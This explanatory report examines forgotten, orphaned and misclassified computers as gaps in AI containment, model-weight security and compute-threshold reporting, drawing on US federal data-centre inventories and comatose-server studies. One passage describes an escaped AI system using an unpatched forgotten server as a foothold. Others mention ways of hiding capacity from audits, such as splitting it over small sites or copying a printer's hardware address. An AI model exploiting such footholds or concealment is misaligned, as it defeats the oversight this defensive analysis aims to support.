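# Forgotten and misclassified computers in AI containment, weight security and compute reporting

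## What forgotten and misclassified compute is, and what it could be used for

Forgotten compute is computing equipment that still runs, or that an organisation still pays for, but that nobody there keeps track of. Misclassified compute is equipment that the organisation tracks but records under the wrong purpose, owner or network. Both are old problems in offices and data centres, where they mostly waste electricity and money. They now also matter for AI, because several kinds of rule start from a list of machines. A developer may promise to keep an AI system inside certain computers, guard every copy of a model or report its computing capacity, but it can keep such a promise only for the machines it knows about.

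An organisation's list of its machines is usually called an asset inventory. It records each machine's owner, location, purpose and status. Five kinds of machine make the inventory hard to keep accurate.

- An idle but owned machine does little or no work, but somebody answers for it. A shop buys extra servers for the December rush and leaves them switched on all year.
- An orphaned server still runs but has no person or team responsible for it. An engineer sets up a machine to produce a weekly sales report and then changes employer, and the report goes on arriving for years.
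- A stale cloud resource is a rented machine, disk, account, address or storage bucket that has outlived its purpose. A team rents a database for a two-week trial, drops the product, and never cancels the rental.
- A misclassified system has a wrong entry in the records. A technician gives a closed laboratory network an internet connection for one afternoon's repair and forgets to unplug it, so the network diagram is wrong from that day on.
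- A deliberately hidden machine is missing from the list because someone wants it to be. In 2018 the electricity utility of Chelan County, in Washington State, found cryptocurrency mines in customers' homes by looking for sustained jumps in power use, as Parshall (2026) recounts in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

A machine can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, a rented server whose project has ended and whose user has left the company is both stale and orphaned.

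Idle, orphaned, stale and misclassified machines come from neglect. Someone who switches off a machine of unknown purpose may break something and take the blame, while leaving it on has no consequences for that person. In *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, Koomey attributes comatose servers, those with no activity for six months or more, to management failures. The best support for this reading comes from sites where managers had lacked both information and a reason to act. After the managers saw the numbers and had a reason to act, these sites cut their comatose share from more than 30 per cent to 8 per cent in a year.

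Hiding a machine differs from forgetting one because the person who hides it reacts to the search. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary lists the concealment methods its inspectors have to expect: false records, dummy items replacing missing ones, material borrowed from another site for an inspection, and obstacles to access. Neglect involves none of these. An ordinary network scan has a fair chance of finding an orphaned server, but someone who hides a machine will have planned for the scan.

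Mistakes and deliberate concealment can leave the same gap in the record. The IAEA defines undeclared nuclear material as material that a state was required to declare but did not, regardless of motive. Undeclared compute can be defined the same way, as capacity that a rule covers but that is missing from the report, by mistake or on purpose. An inspector who finds an unlisted server often cannot tell which it is. If the records contain many innocent errors, anyone caught hiding a machine can claim that it was another one.

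### What depends on the list

Containment means keeping an AI system within the machines, networks and permissions meant for it. Engineers look for every route out and close it by blocking connections, removing stored passwords and limiting which other computers the system can reach. They can close only the routes they know about, so a forgotten server connected to both the closed network and the office network remains an open route.

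Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's consent or supervision. The developer therefore has to guard every disk that holds a copy, including one with a spare copy that someone made before a move to new servers two years ago.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre GPU. Because accelerators differ in speed, people often count them in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The specification page Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists a headline figure of 1,979 trillion, but that speed depends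 on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity the figure is half as large, so a report that uses the headline figure can overstate a firm's capacity by a factor of two.

Some laws and draft treaties impose duties above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the threshold can be a total amount of computation, in FLOP, or a processing speed, in FLOP/s. A firm checks whether it has crossed the threshold by adding up the compute of the machines on its list. If enough accelerators are missing from the list, the total can fall below a threshold that the firm has in fact crossed.

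### Completeness and correctness

A list of machines is complete if it includes every machine in scope, and correct if it accurately describes what each listed machine is and does. Parshall applies the same distinction to AI chips, where completeness means accounting for all the chips that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips do what their owner declared.

The terms come from nuclear inspection, and so does the best-known case of confusing them. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the inspection reports showed no significant diversion of material (Hansard, 1991), yet Iraq had evaded the safeguards in its attempt to develop a nuclear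 weapons capability. Even if the findings were all correct, they covered only the declared areas. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen its ability to verify the completeness of a state's declaration as well as its correctness, which led to a new model agreement in 1997.

Suppose a company lists 1,000 servers, and an auditor picks 100 of them at random and finds that all 100 match their records. If 3 per cent of the entries were wrong, the sample would include at least one error about 95 times in 100, so the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 30 entries are wrong. Now suppose the building also contains 200 servers that are not on the list. The sample could not have included them, so the auditor would have got the same result if there were 2,000 unlisted servers or none. Checking all 1,000 listed servers would not have helped either. To learn anything about the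 unlisted ones, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the racks or the electricity bill, and compare it with the list.

Misclassifying a computer makes the inventory incorrect, and filtering the inventory by machine type then produces an incomplete list. For example, an IT department might enter a machine with eight accelerators as a graphics workstation. If a compliance officer later asks for all AI servers, the report will omit that machine even though it is in the inventory.

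Much of the work on AI treaties has focused on correctness. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing unmonitored chips. They compared eight proposals and found that the first task got the most attention. The other two, which would make the monitored set complete, got less.

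### Holding, running and training a model

How much a missing machine matters depends on what someone could do with it. Storing a large model, running it and training one from scratch require very different amounts of hardware, so it makes little sense to talk about "missing compute" in general.

Storing a model takes only disk space. The amount depends on how many bits developers use for each weight, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI chips, notes that they have been moving to shorter formats, which need less storage and less computation. At 8 bits (one byte) each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte (TB). vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* describes Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a trillion-parameter model that ships with 8-bit weights. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.78 trillion weights, but most of them take only about 4 bits, so the whole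 model takes up 1.56 TB, according to the American chip maker AMD (2026). An ordinary server with a 2 TB drive can store either model, even if it has an old processor and no accelerator.

A model's weights have to be in fast memory for it to run at a useful speed, because the chips read from them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a terabyte of weights would fill twelve and a half H100s and leave no room for the text in progress. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is two servers, which together have sixteen chips and 1,280 GB. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, gives the same minimum for Kimi K2, using sixteen H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market). In the guide's sample test, the sixteen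 chips produced about 31 tokens a second.

The number of accelerators needed to run a model depends on how much memory each one has. In July 2026 AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have 288 GiB (about 309 GB) of memory each. The weights took about 191 GiB per accelerator, and a text of a million tokens would have added about 14 GiB. So a model almost three times the size of Kimi K2 needs half as many accelerators. An audit limited to groups of at least sixteen accelerators would miss that server, even though it has nearly twice the memory of sixteen H100s. Total memory is therefore a better measure than the number of accelerators for judging whether hardware can run a large model.

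A user who can accept slow output can manage with even less hardware. Many large models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, for example, uses about 32 billion of its trillion. The remaining weights can stay in ordinary memory, and the server's main processors can do part of the arithmetic. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSeek-V3, a model of 671 billion weights, on a machine with two ordinary server processors and one A100, an older Nvidia accelerator. With existing software, the machine produced 4.68 tokens a second, or about 400,000 a day, which is far too slow for a business with many customers but plenty for one user. The researchers' own software was between 1.7 and 4.9 times as fast as existing systems across their tests, and they report that it can serve models on the trillion-parameter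 scale from one server with a single consumer-grade GPU. Such a server needs at least hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory.

Training is a matter of total arithmetic. The time it takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips deliver on average. They lose the rest waiting for data and for each other. Take 40 per cent as a reasonable value, and 10^25 FLOP as the target, the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Sixteen H100s then deliver 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, and need 1.6 billion seconds. That is 50 years.

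| Machines | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 50 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 290 days |
| 20,000 H100s | 20,000 | 15 days |
| 10,000 ordinary two-processor servers from 2017 | about 31 | 26 years |

Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could finish a run a hundred times larger, of 10^27 FLOP, within two years, on generous assumptions that include constant uptime. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 40,000. These figures are for training a large model from scratch, and adjusting a finished model takes far less compute.

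Two forgotten servers with eight H100s each are thus enough to run a very large model but useless for training one. Small groups of chips can be combined, because some methods spread one training run over many sites, each of which keeps a full copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. But someone has to set up and coordinate such a run, and that is also true of chips that different organisations have each forgotten. Training on missing machines is therefore a concern mainly when someone has hidden them, much more than when they have been neglected.

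### What an ordinary forgotten server is good for

Most forgotten machines have no accelerators. The last row of the table comes from an entry in TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, for a system built in 2017 from a common server processor, the 20-core Xeon Gold 6148. Its 11,520 cores have a combined peak of 0.88 quadrillion operations per second. A server with two of these processors therefore has a peak of about 3 trillion operations per second, and 10,000 such servers are equivalent to about 31 H100s. This somewhat understates the old machines, because their figure is for 64-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit ones. With 32-bit numbers the servers' peak roughly doubles, to about 60 H100s, which is still few for 10,000 servers.

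The old servers would also use some 160 times as much power as H100s for the same nominal arithmetic. The 2017 system drew 141 kilowatts, or about 490 watts for every 40 cores, so 10,000 servers at full load would draw 4.9 megawatts. Parshall estimates that an H100 in use draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server around it but not the cooling. In conventional training, machines exchange results after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building, but forgotten servers are scattered over offices, cupboards and networks. Few organisations would have 10,000 forgotten servers. Koomey estimates that about a quarter of servers are comatose in firms that have not dealt with the problem, so such a firm would need a fleet of about 40,000.

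Newer servers are a partial exception. Since 2022 Intel has built matrix units into its Xeon processors. *CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these raise a processor's theoretical peak from about 18 to about 144 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chen and colleagues give a peak of 73.7 trillion for a processor of the same generation, probably because they count a multiplication and its addition as one operation where others count two. With standard software, they measured 5.4 trillion. *DualPace* (2026), a paper on splitting the work of running models between GPUs and ordinary processors, cites higher measured speeds of 20 trillion for that generation and 40 trillion for a later one. If the 20 trillion figure is for one processor, 10,000 two-processor servers could do about as much raw arithmetic as 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

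That is too much to ignore, but leaving ordinary processors out seems reasonable at present. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether other chips could also be used to break an agreement, and Epoch AI's hardware database does not include ordinary processors either. Servers with matrix units are still fairly new, so they are less likely to have been forgotten, and the problem of scattered networks applies to them too. The case for leaving them out will weaken as they age.

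An old server can give an intruder a foothold, a machine to enter first and then use to reach others. Koomey warns that comatose servers have probably missed the latest security patches, which makes them easier to break into, and a break-in is less likely to be noticed on a machine that nobody uses. An AI system that had escaped its containment could use such a server in the same way, and a thief could store a terabyte of stolen weights on it before moving them elsewhere. These uses need little computing power, so a server from 2017 would work as well as a new one.

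Almost all the forgotten machines that matter as AI capacity are accelerators. These should be much rarer than other forgotten machines, if only because they are expensive. Son and colleagues price five H100s at up to $200,000, and at that price sixteen would cost about $640,000. Koomey's samples don't show how many organisations lose track of accelerators, because they date from 2014 and 2015, when few firms owned any. But one forgotten server with eight H100s has the rated speed of about 2,600 of the 2017 servers. A search for missing AI capacity can therefore start with accelerators and skip most other machines, but a search for footholds and stray copies of weights has to include those machines too.

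## Deciding which machines must be on the list

Whether a list of machines is complete depends on the rule for which machines belong on it. Changing the rule can add machines to the list or remove them, even if nobody has bought, moved or unplugged anything. This has happened several times to the US federal government's count of its own data centres. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, wrote the definitions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the results and disagreed with OMB about what they meant.

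### How the federal count rose and fell

OMB began its consolidation programme in 2010 to save money by closing outdated or duplicate data centres. Most of the figures below come from GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2020), but the figure of about 6,000 comes from the news site ExecutiveGov.

| Date | Data centres reported | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 432 | Before the consolidation programme |
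| July 2010 | 2,094 | First inventories under the programme |
| 2013 | about 6,000 | OMB removed a minimum size of 500 square feet |
| August 2016 | 5,607 | OMB extended the definition to any room with a server |
| August 2018 | 5,916 | Same definition |
| Start of fiscal year 2019 | 4,907 | Same definition, operating data centres only |
| Start of fiscal year 2019 | 2,727 | Recount under the narrower definition of June 2019 |

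The table shows almost fourteen times as many data centres in 2018 as in 1998 if its counts are read as a single series. GAO's report opens by attributing the increase to growing demand for computing, but a footnote adds that OMB's changing definitions contributed. The two causes are hard to separate because only one date in the series, the start of fiscal year 2019, has counts under two definitions.

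In 2010 officials had expected about 1,100 data centres, but agencies reported almost 1,000 more. Federal News Network relayed two explanations: the government had refined its definition during the count, and the agencies' tools had gaps. Doug Duenkel, an executive at the company Knight Point Systems, said that automated systems might not have counted servers that cost less than $2,500 or had no IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. Ignoring cheap purchases saves work, and a scanner that checks network addresses one by one can't find a machine without one. But Duenkel had not measured the effect of these gaps, so it is unclear how many of the extra data centres they account for.

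The higher figure was incomplete too. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2011) found that only one of 24 agencies had submitted a complete inventory and that 14 had not listed all their data centres. OMB had not asked agencies to document how they checked their data, but it then required each agency's chief information officer to sign a letter describing the checks and any limitations of the inventory. By August 2015, the 22 agencies that GAO had faulted for incomplete inventories had filled most of the gaps.

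Meanwhile OMB had dropped the 500-square-foot minimum, and the count of data centres rose from 3,000 to 6,000 within a few months. An OMB spokeswoman told ExecutiveGov that this reflected a new method and better reporting, "not a large increase in the actual number of data centers".

The widest definition came in August 2016, in the memo *Data Center Optimization Initiative (DCOI)* (Scott, 2016). Scott, the federal chief information officer, told agencies to count any room with at least one working server, whether they used it for production, testing, development or anything else. They were to leave out rooms with only print servers or network equipment. A "tiered" data centre had a separate space, an uninterruptible power supply, its own cooling and a backup generator, and a room that lacked any of these was "non-tiered". Scott wanted agencies to close at least 60 per cent of the non-tiered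 rooms by the end of fiscal year 2018, and eventually all of them, because server rooms and closets "pose security risks and management challenges".

Scott's successor, Kent (2019), took most of these rooms off the list. *Update to Data Center Optimization Initiative (DCOI)* told agencies to report "purpose-built physically separate and dedicated spaces" that met certain criteria. According to GAO, a space had to have at least one rack of servers or larger computers, together with dedicated backup power or cooling. Agencies no longer had to list server closets, telecom closets, individual file servers or single computers acting as servers. They had also been reporting some working data centres as closets just because those rooms had no backup generator, and Kent wanted these treated as full data centres.

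The new definition gave 2,180 fewer data centres than the old one for the same date. Agencies physically closed 102 in the first eleven months of that fiscal year. A few real closures also went unrecorded. The Environmental Protection Agency closed three facilities as planned, but they had since stopped counting as data centres, so its inventory showed no closures.

Many of the rooms that left the list were much bigger than closets. GAO found 260 rooms larger than 1,000 square feet that agencies intended to keep running. The Social Security Administration had five larger than 8,000 square feet, and the State Department had two of at least 10,000. A simple size test would have kept all of them on the list, but the 2019 test depends on what a room was built for and how it is equipped, so a large room can fail it.

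A year later, GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021) put the number of data centres excluded since May 2019 at about 4,500. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, because subtracting 4,500 from 4,907 leaves about 400, and agencies had expected to have 2,441 at the end of fiscal year 2019. The 4,500 may include rooms that agencies removed later, or closed ones still listed in their inventories. The news site Nextgov reported that Representative Gerry Connolly, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, spoke at a hearing of exempting 80 per cent of data centres, but the drop from 4,907 to 2,727 is 44 per cent.

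### Saving money and keeping track

Kent argued for the narrower definition mainly on grounds of cost. Agencies had saved little by consolidating small rooms, and making those rooms more efficient could cost many times what it saved. Moving some systems to a distant data centre also slowed them down. Kent argued that earlier guidance had "inflated the apparent number" of data centres, since agencies had not built that many new ones. At the same House hearing, Kent said that the count had come to include printers, weather stations and MRI machines. Weather stations are a better example than printers, because a computer that has to sit beside its sensors is a poor candidate for consolidation, and Scott had already left out rooms with only print servers.

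GAO objected on security grounds. Each location is a possible way into an agency's networks, and OMB had called such rooms a risk three years earlier. GAO warned that agencies might lose track of the vulnerabilities there if they stopped reporting the locations. OMB replied that the programme had never been meant to track security risks, which other laws and policies covered. It asked GAO to remove cybersecurity from the report's title and text, but GAO refused.

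GAO warned of a possible risk and cited no break-in through one of the dropped rooms. OMB was also right that the security laws still applied to those rooms, but an agency can apply the laws only to rooms it knows about, and the inventory had been a separate record of where they were. GAO's remedy would also have met most of OMB's concern about cost, because agencies would have kept listing the small rooms without having to close or improve them. According to MeriTalk, the Department of Labor's chief information officer told a House hearing in 2021 that the department tracked every tiered and non-tiered data centre regardless of the rules. OMB never adopted the remedy, and GAO stopped pursuing it after the programme's legal basis expired in October 2022.

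### Letting each agency define "underutilised"

OMB reported in 2009 that some federal servers were in use as little as 5 per cent of the time. Scott's memo required every agency to score at least 65 per cent, calculated by multiplying the average share of time its servers were busy by the share of its data centres that had full automated monitoring. An agency with servers busy 80 per cent of the time but full monitoring in only half its data centres would score 40 per cent. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the agency had idle servers or too little monitoring.

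Kent dropped this measure, partly because an average doesn't help anyone find idle machines. Kent also argued that a server running at the target level was more likely to be close to failure than well managed. From 2019, agencies instead counted their underutilised production servers. OMB expected them to consider at least processor use and storage, but let them choose the method.

GAO found in 2021 that agencies' definitions of an underutilised server varied widely. If one agency counted servers whose processors were busy less than 10 per cent of the time, and another used 40 per cent, the same thousand servers could appear as 50 underutilised machines in one report and 400 in the other. Agencies no longer had to report actual use, so nobody could recalculate the counts on a common basis. The measure also left out the total number of servers, which an auditor would need to work out a percentage.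 Eighteen agencies met their 2019 target for server use, compared with eleven for each of two other measures, and some of that success may be due to how they defined "underutilised". In August 2024 OMB told GAO that it was still working on the problem.

A fixed definition, such as Koomey's six months without activity, makes counts comparable but misses a server that does a little pointless work every day. If an inventory also stored the raw readings of processor, memory and network use, each organisation could keep its own threshold and an auditor could apply a common one.

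### What the federal rules say now

Congress replaced the consolidation rules with the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023, which concentrated on security and reliability. *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (Martorana, 2025) redefined a data centre as a building or dedicated space in a fixed location that housed servers or similar equipment and was "actively used" to host information or systems that people or other machines reached from elsewhere. The definition had no minimum size and did not depend on what the room was built for, so a dedicated server closet could count again. Space that an agency rented in a shared commercial data centre could also count, but most commercial cloud services did not.

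Active use is the wrong condition for a rule meant to find forgotten machines, and it creates a new gap. An agency could in good faith leave out a room full of comatose servers because nobody is using them.

Both the law and the guidance had expired by 1 October 2026. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June would have extended the law to 2031, and in November GAO asked Congress in *Federal Data Centers* to renew or replace it. GAO also found that only ten of the 21 agencies with data centres fully met the requirement to monitor them with automated tools. Nine partly met it and two did not meet it at all, eight years after Scott's deadline for installing such tools. The government publishes compliance data on its page *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*, but the agencies report those data themselves. Nine agencies told GAO that they used automated tools, but their documents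 did not always support this.

### Rooms, devices or capability

Anyone who writes an inventory rule for AI, or defines the computing that an AI law covers, has to choose what to count. How serious an omission looks depends on the unit they choose. For example, a hypothetical company has one hall of 200 ordinary servers from 2017, ten cupboards with one such server each, and a converted laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each. That makes 12 rooms, 212 servers and about 16.7 H100-equivalents.

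| Left off the list | Share of rooms | Share of servers | Share of AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | 8% | 1% | 96% |
| The ten cupboards | 83% | 5% | 0.2% |

Under a definition like the one from 2019, the company could leave out both the laboratory and the cupboards, since neither was built to hold computers.

Counting rooms is the easiest method, because rooms don't move and an inspector can check them with a floor plan and keys. But a room count doesn't show what is in the rooms, and it misses machines rented in someone else's building.

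Counting capability, in H100-equivalents or total accelerator memory, works best for a compute threshold. It takes more expertise, because somebody has to know each chip's specifications and convert them consistently. If the company used only this count, it could also ignore the servers in the cupboards, which an intruder could still use.

Counting devices takes the most work, because servers come and go too often for people to track by hand. The federal agencies' slow progress with automated tools suggests that organisations will find this difficult. Still, a device list is the most useful of the three. If each entry records the machine's room, accelerators, memory and storage, the company can work out the other two counts from the list and search it for footholds and for disks large enough to hold a model.

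### Size floors, labels and exclusions

A minimum size saves work on small sites, but one that made sense for file servers can leave a lot of AI hardware off the list. Scott's memo allowed 30 square feet for each rack, so a room just under the old 500-square-foot minimum has space for about 16 racks. With one eight-H100 server in each, it would hold 128 accelerators. Kent required advanced energy metering only in data centres above 100 kilowatts. At Parshall's estimate of about one kilowatt per H100, an AI inventory with that minimum could leave out a site with twelve of these servers, which is enough to run six copies of Kimi K2. A minimum price of $2,500 per machine would miss hardly any accelerators, but it could miss an old server with a copy of the weights on its disk.

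Floors for individual sites also encourage owners who want to hide capacity to spread it over several small sites. A floor on an owner's total capacity avoids this, but the owner still has to count the small sites to calculate the total. It seems better to list every site and use the floor to decide how much detail each entry needs.

Machines labelled "test", "legacy" or "non-production" should be on the list, because an owner can change a label without touching the machine, and a test cluster can have the same accelerators and hold the same weights as a production cluster. Exempting these machines would make the list shorter and easier to maintain, since test machines in particular change often. Kent left test, development, backup and standby servers out of the measure of underuse but still required agencies to list the ones in their reported data centres. This is a good model for AI inventories,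 because the label affects what the owner has to do about a machine but not whether it is listed.

A rule also needs a condition for taking a machine off the list. Scott counted a data centre as closed once it no longer housed servers or no longer used power for them, so switching everything off was enough. That is reasonable if the aim is to save electricity, but a disk keeps its contents without power. For weight security, a machine should stay on the list until someone has wiped or destroyed its disks and recorded it.

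Machines that the definition excludes should go on a second list, with the reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who approved it. In 2019 an agency could ask OMB to drop a facility from the inventory and treat 30 days of silence as consent. OMB kept no record of its decisions, so an outsider could not tell whether anyone had reviewed a request. GAO reports that by June 2021 OMB had added columns for exemptions and approvals to the inventory.

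With a list of exclusions, an auditor can reconcile one year's total with the next:

new total = old total + additions − closures − exclusions.

Each of the 2,180 data centres that disappeared in the 2019 recount would have its own line, and it would be easy to find out what the later figure of 4,500 included. Keeping the second list takes staff time, and the list needs protection because an intruder could use it to find the machines that get the least attention. It also covers only machines that someone knew about and chose to leave out, so a server everyone has forgotten will be on neither list.

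## Finding physical servers that nobody uses or owns

After an organisation decides which machines belong in its inventory, it has to find them. For physical servers, this means looking for comatose servers, which run without doing any work, and for servers missing from the inventory. The two groups overlap, but a comatose server can be correctly listed, and an unlisted server can be in constant use. The best-known measurements count only comatose servers.

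### How many servers are comatose

Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor, a partner at the consultancy Anthesis. In *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’* (2015), they analysed six months of data from nearly 4,000 servers at five sites and found that 30 per cent were comatose. The data came from customers of TSO Logic, which sold software for spotting waste in data centres. Koomey and Taylor excluded servers that were waiting to go into service, so the figure covers abandoned servers and spare ones that nobody would ever need. They then applied the 30 per cent to a global count of 35 million servers and estimated that about 10 million were comatose worldwide, though five sites are a small sample for a global estimate.

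*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) repeated the exercise with data from 2015. Four of the five original sites took part again and seven new ones joined, making the sample about four times as large. It also included 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them.

TSO Logic's software measured network traffic, users, connections, processor use and memory use every five minutes. It grouped the readings into 15-minute periods and marked each period as active or inactive. A server counted as active if at least 5 per cent of its periods were active, idle if some but fewer than 5 per cent were, and comatose if none were. Koomey and Taylor don't say how high a reading had to be to count as activity. The software must have ignored some background work, because even an abandoned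 server usually installs updates and responds to the backup system.

| What they measured | Year of data | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| The first five sites | 2014 | 30% |
| The four of these that stayed in the study | 2014 | 34% |
| The same four sites | 2015 | 8% |
| The seven new sites | 2015 | 23% |
| All eleven sites | 2015 | about 20% |
| The first five sites and the seven new ones | 2014 and 2015 | 25% |
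| Virtual machines at the eleven sites | 2015 | about 30% |
| Host servers at the eleven sites | 2015 | about 10% |

The 25 per cent figure is the corrected estimate for companies that had done nothing about comatose servers. Koomey and Taylor combined the old data from the first five sites with the new data from the other seven, because the four returning sites had cleaned up by 2015.

The figures for virtual machines and their hosts appear inconsistent only because of how comatose hosts were defined. A host counted as comatose only if it had no virtual machines or showed no activity. A host with one busy virtual machine and nineteen dead ones therefore counted as active, and checking only the hosts would miss the dead ones.

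Koomey and Taylor's description of the test also contains an error or an omission. They say the six months contained 5,760 quarter-hours, but six months have about 17,500. The lower figure equals only 60 full days. It also equals 180 eight-hour days, but they don't mention limiting the readings to working hours. A server that prepares quarterly accounts could have counted as comatose if the readings covered only 60 days, as could one that runs jobs at night if they covered only working hours.

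The sample is a bigger problem. Koomey and Taylor studied the sites that one vendor could offer, and companies that buy software to find waste may have more of it than others, or may already manage their servers better. They warn against drawing precise conclusions until much larger samples exist. The software also had to reach a server over the network to measure it, so a machine that nobody had added to it was probably not in the sample. The 25 per cent is therefore the share of known servers that did nothing, so it can't be used to estimate how many servers are missing from inventories.

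These figures are now about a decade old, and no newer measurement with the same design is known. The last post on Koomey Analytics' *comatose servers* page dates from April 2017. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, a US government guide, still relies on the 2015 study, along with a newspaper report of a data centre near Atlanta where more than half the servers were comatose. The public summary of the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) has no figure for comatose servers. It reports that organisations now run more of their computing work in data centres and services operated by other companies than in their own data centres, so the kind of site that Koomey and Taylor studied has become less typical.

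Both studies measured ordinary company servers, so their figures shouldn't be applied to AI clusters. Low use of GPUs in rented clusters is a separate issue, because a customer is paying for those machines.

### What happened when managers saw the figures

Koomey and Taylor credit the fall from 34 to 8 per cent at the four returning sites to managers who saw the figures and acted on them. Some of the sites also added servers between the two measurements, which lowers the comatose share even if nobody removes anything. The published figures allow a rough check of how much this growth mattered. The four sites had about 3,000 servers in 2014, of which about 1,000 were comatose. For those 1,000 to make up only 8 per cent of the total, the sites would have needed nearly 13,000 servers in 2015. The shares in the table imply that they had about 3,200, so growth explains very little of the fall.

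If the site that left the study had stayed and removed none of its comatose servers, the share across all five sites would still have fallen from 30 to about 10 per cent. That site had about 1,000 servers, and the difference between the 30 and 34 per cent figures implies that about 18 per cent of them were comatose.

The sites almost certainly removed hundreds of comatose servers within a year, but it is less certain that they did so because they saw the data. The study had no comparison group of sites that were measured but not shown the results, and companies also remove old servers when they replace hardware or move to the cloud. With only four sites, one large project like that could account for much of the change. Still, the managers removed the machines soon after seeing the data, so the data probably helped.

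It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Koomey and Taylor planned to measure the same sites again in 2016, but no results seem to have appeared. They also don't report whether anyone wiped the disks of the removed machines.

### Searching for machines step by step

A search usually begins with methods that cover many machines with little effort and ends with those that require someone to go to each machine. Each method relies on a different trace, such as a network address or a power reading, and misses machines that don't leave that trace.

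**Network scan.** A scanner sends messages to every address in a range and records which ones answer. Scanning takes little work and can find machines that nobody remembers. It misses machines that are switched off, block its messages, sit on a network it can't reach or have addresses outside the ranges it was set to scan. CISA (2022), the US agency that sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, notes that trying every address is feasible only on smaller networks that use IPv4, the older address system. A single standard network on IPv6, the newer system, has 2^64 addresses, and a scanner that tried a million of them a second would need more than half a million years.

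**Software agent.** An agent is a small program that runs on a machine and can tell a central system which processor, accelerators and software the machine has and how busy it is. This makes it the best of these methods for checking whether an entry is correct. But somebody has to install it, so it will be missing from servers that nobody knows about. CISA also warns that machines can "fall off the management tool due to inactivity", which is a particular problem when the aim is to find inactive machines.

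A network switch keeps a table of the hardware addresses recently active at each of its ports, which can show roughly where an unknown machine is plugged in. Many networks also have a DHCP server, which assigns temporary network addresses to machines that request them and logs each request. These records can reveal a machine that did not respond to the scanner. However, servers often have fixed addresses and don't request one, and a switch usually deletes a machine's entry after the machine has sent nothing for some minutes. Someone who wants to hide a machine can also give it the hardware address of a listed printer.

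Network traffic also helps to show whether a machine is in use. ENERGY STAR advises checking what kind of traffic a server receives. If the traffic comes only from the backup system, the antivirus server and the server that manages logins, probably nobody is using the server.

**Power readings.** An engineer can add up what the listed machines on a circuit should draw and compare the total with the meter reading. Koomey and Taylor describe a 2012 clean-up in which companies switched off about 20,000 comatose servers and saved about 5 megawatts, or 250 watts per server. In a room that draws 100 kilowatts, one such server uses 0.25% of the power, which is easy to miss among normal changes in load. A busy server with eight H100s draws about 8 kilowatts and would be hard to overlook. Power readings are therefore much better for finding AI capacity than for finding a small machine that an intruder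 could use. They also don't cover machines on unmetered circuits, and a higher reading than expected could come from either an unlisted server or a listed one that is working harder than expected.

**Physical walk-through.** Someone goes from room to room, checks the label on every machine and compares it with the list. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) notes that devices not connected to the network need manual discovery like this. A walk-through is also the only one of these methods that can find a switched-off server. But it is slow and covers only rooms people know about and can enter. A person looking at a rack can't see virtual machines and often can't tell what a server is for.

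**Finding an owner.** After finding a machine, the searcher can look for the person responsible in purchase records, recent logins and the programs it runs. In a 2010 survey of IT managers cited by ENERGY STAR, 35 per cent identified unused servers by regularly asking the owners of the applications on them. Another 22 per cent relied on low use in monitoring tools, and a third had not tried to identify unused servers. Asking works only if the owner is still there and answers honestly. Some owners pay nothing to keep a server, so they will say they need it even if they don't. ENERGY STAR also reports that IT staff like to keep spare machines "just in case".

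Even a known system can have incomplete records. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) examined the eleven federal systems most in need of modernisation. One was a 30-year-old Department of Commerce system, and department officials could not supply information about the hardware the Census Bureau used for it.

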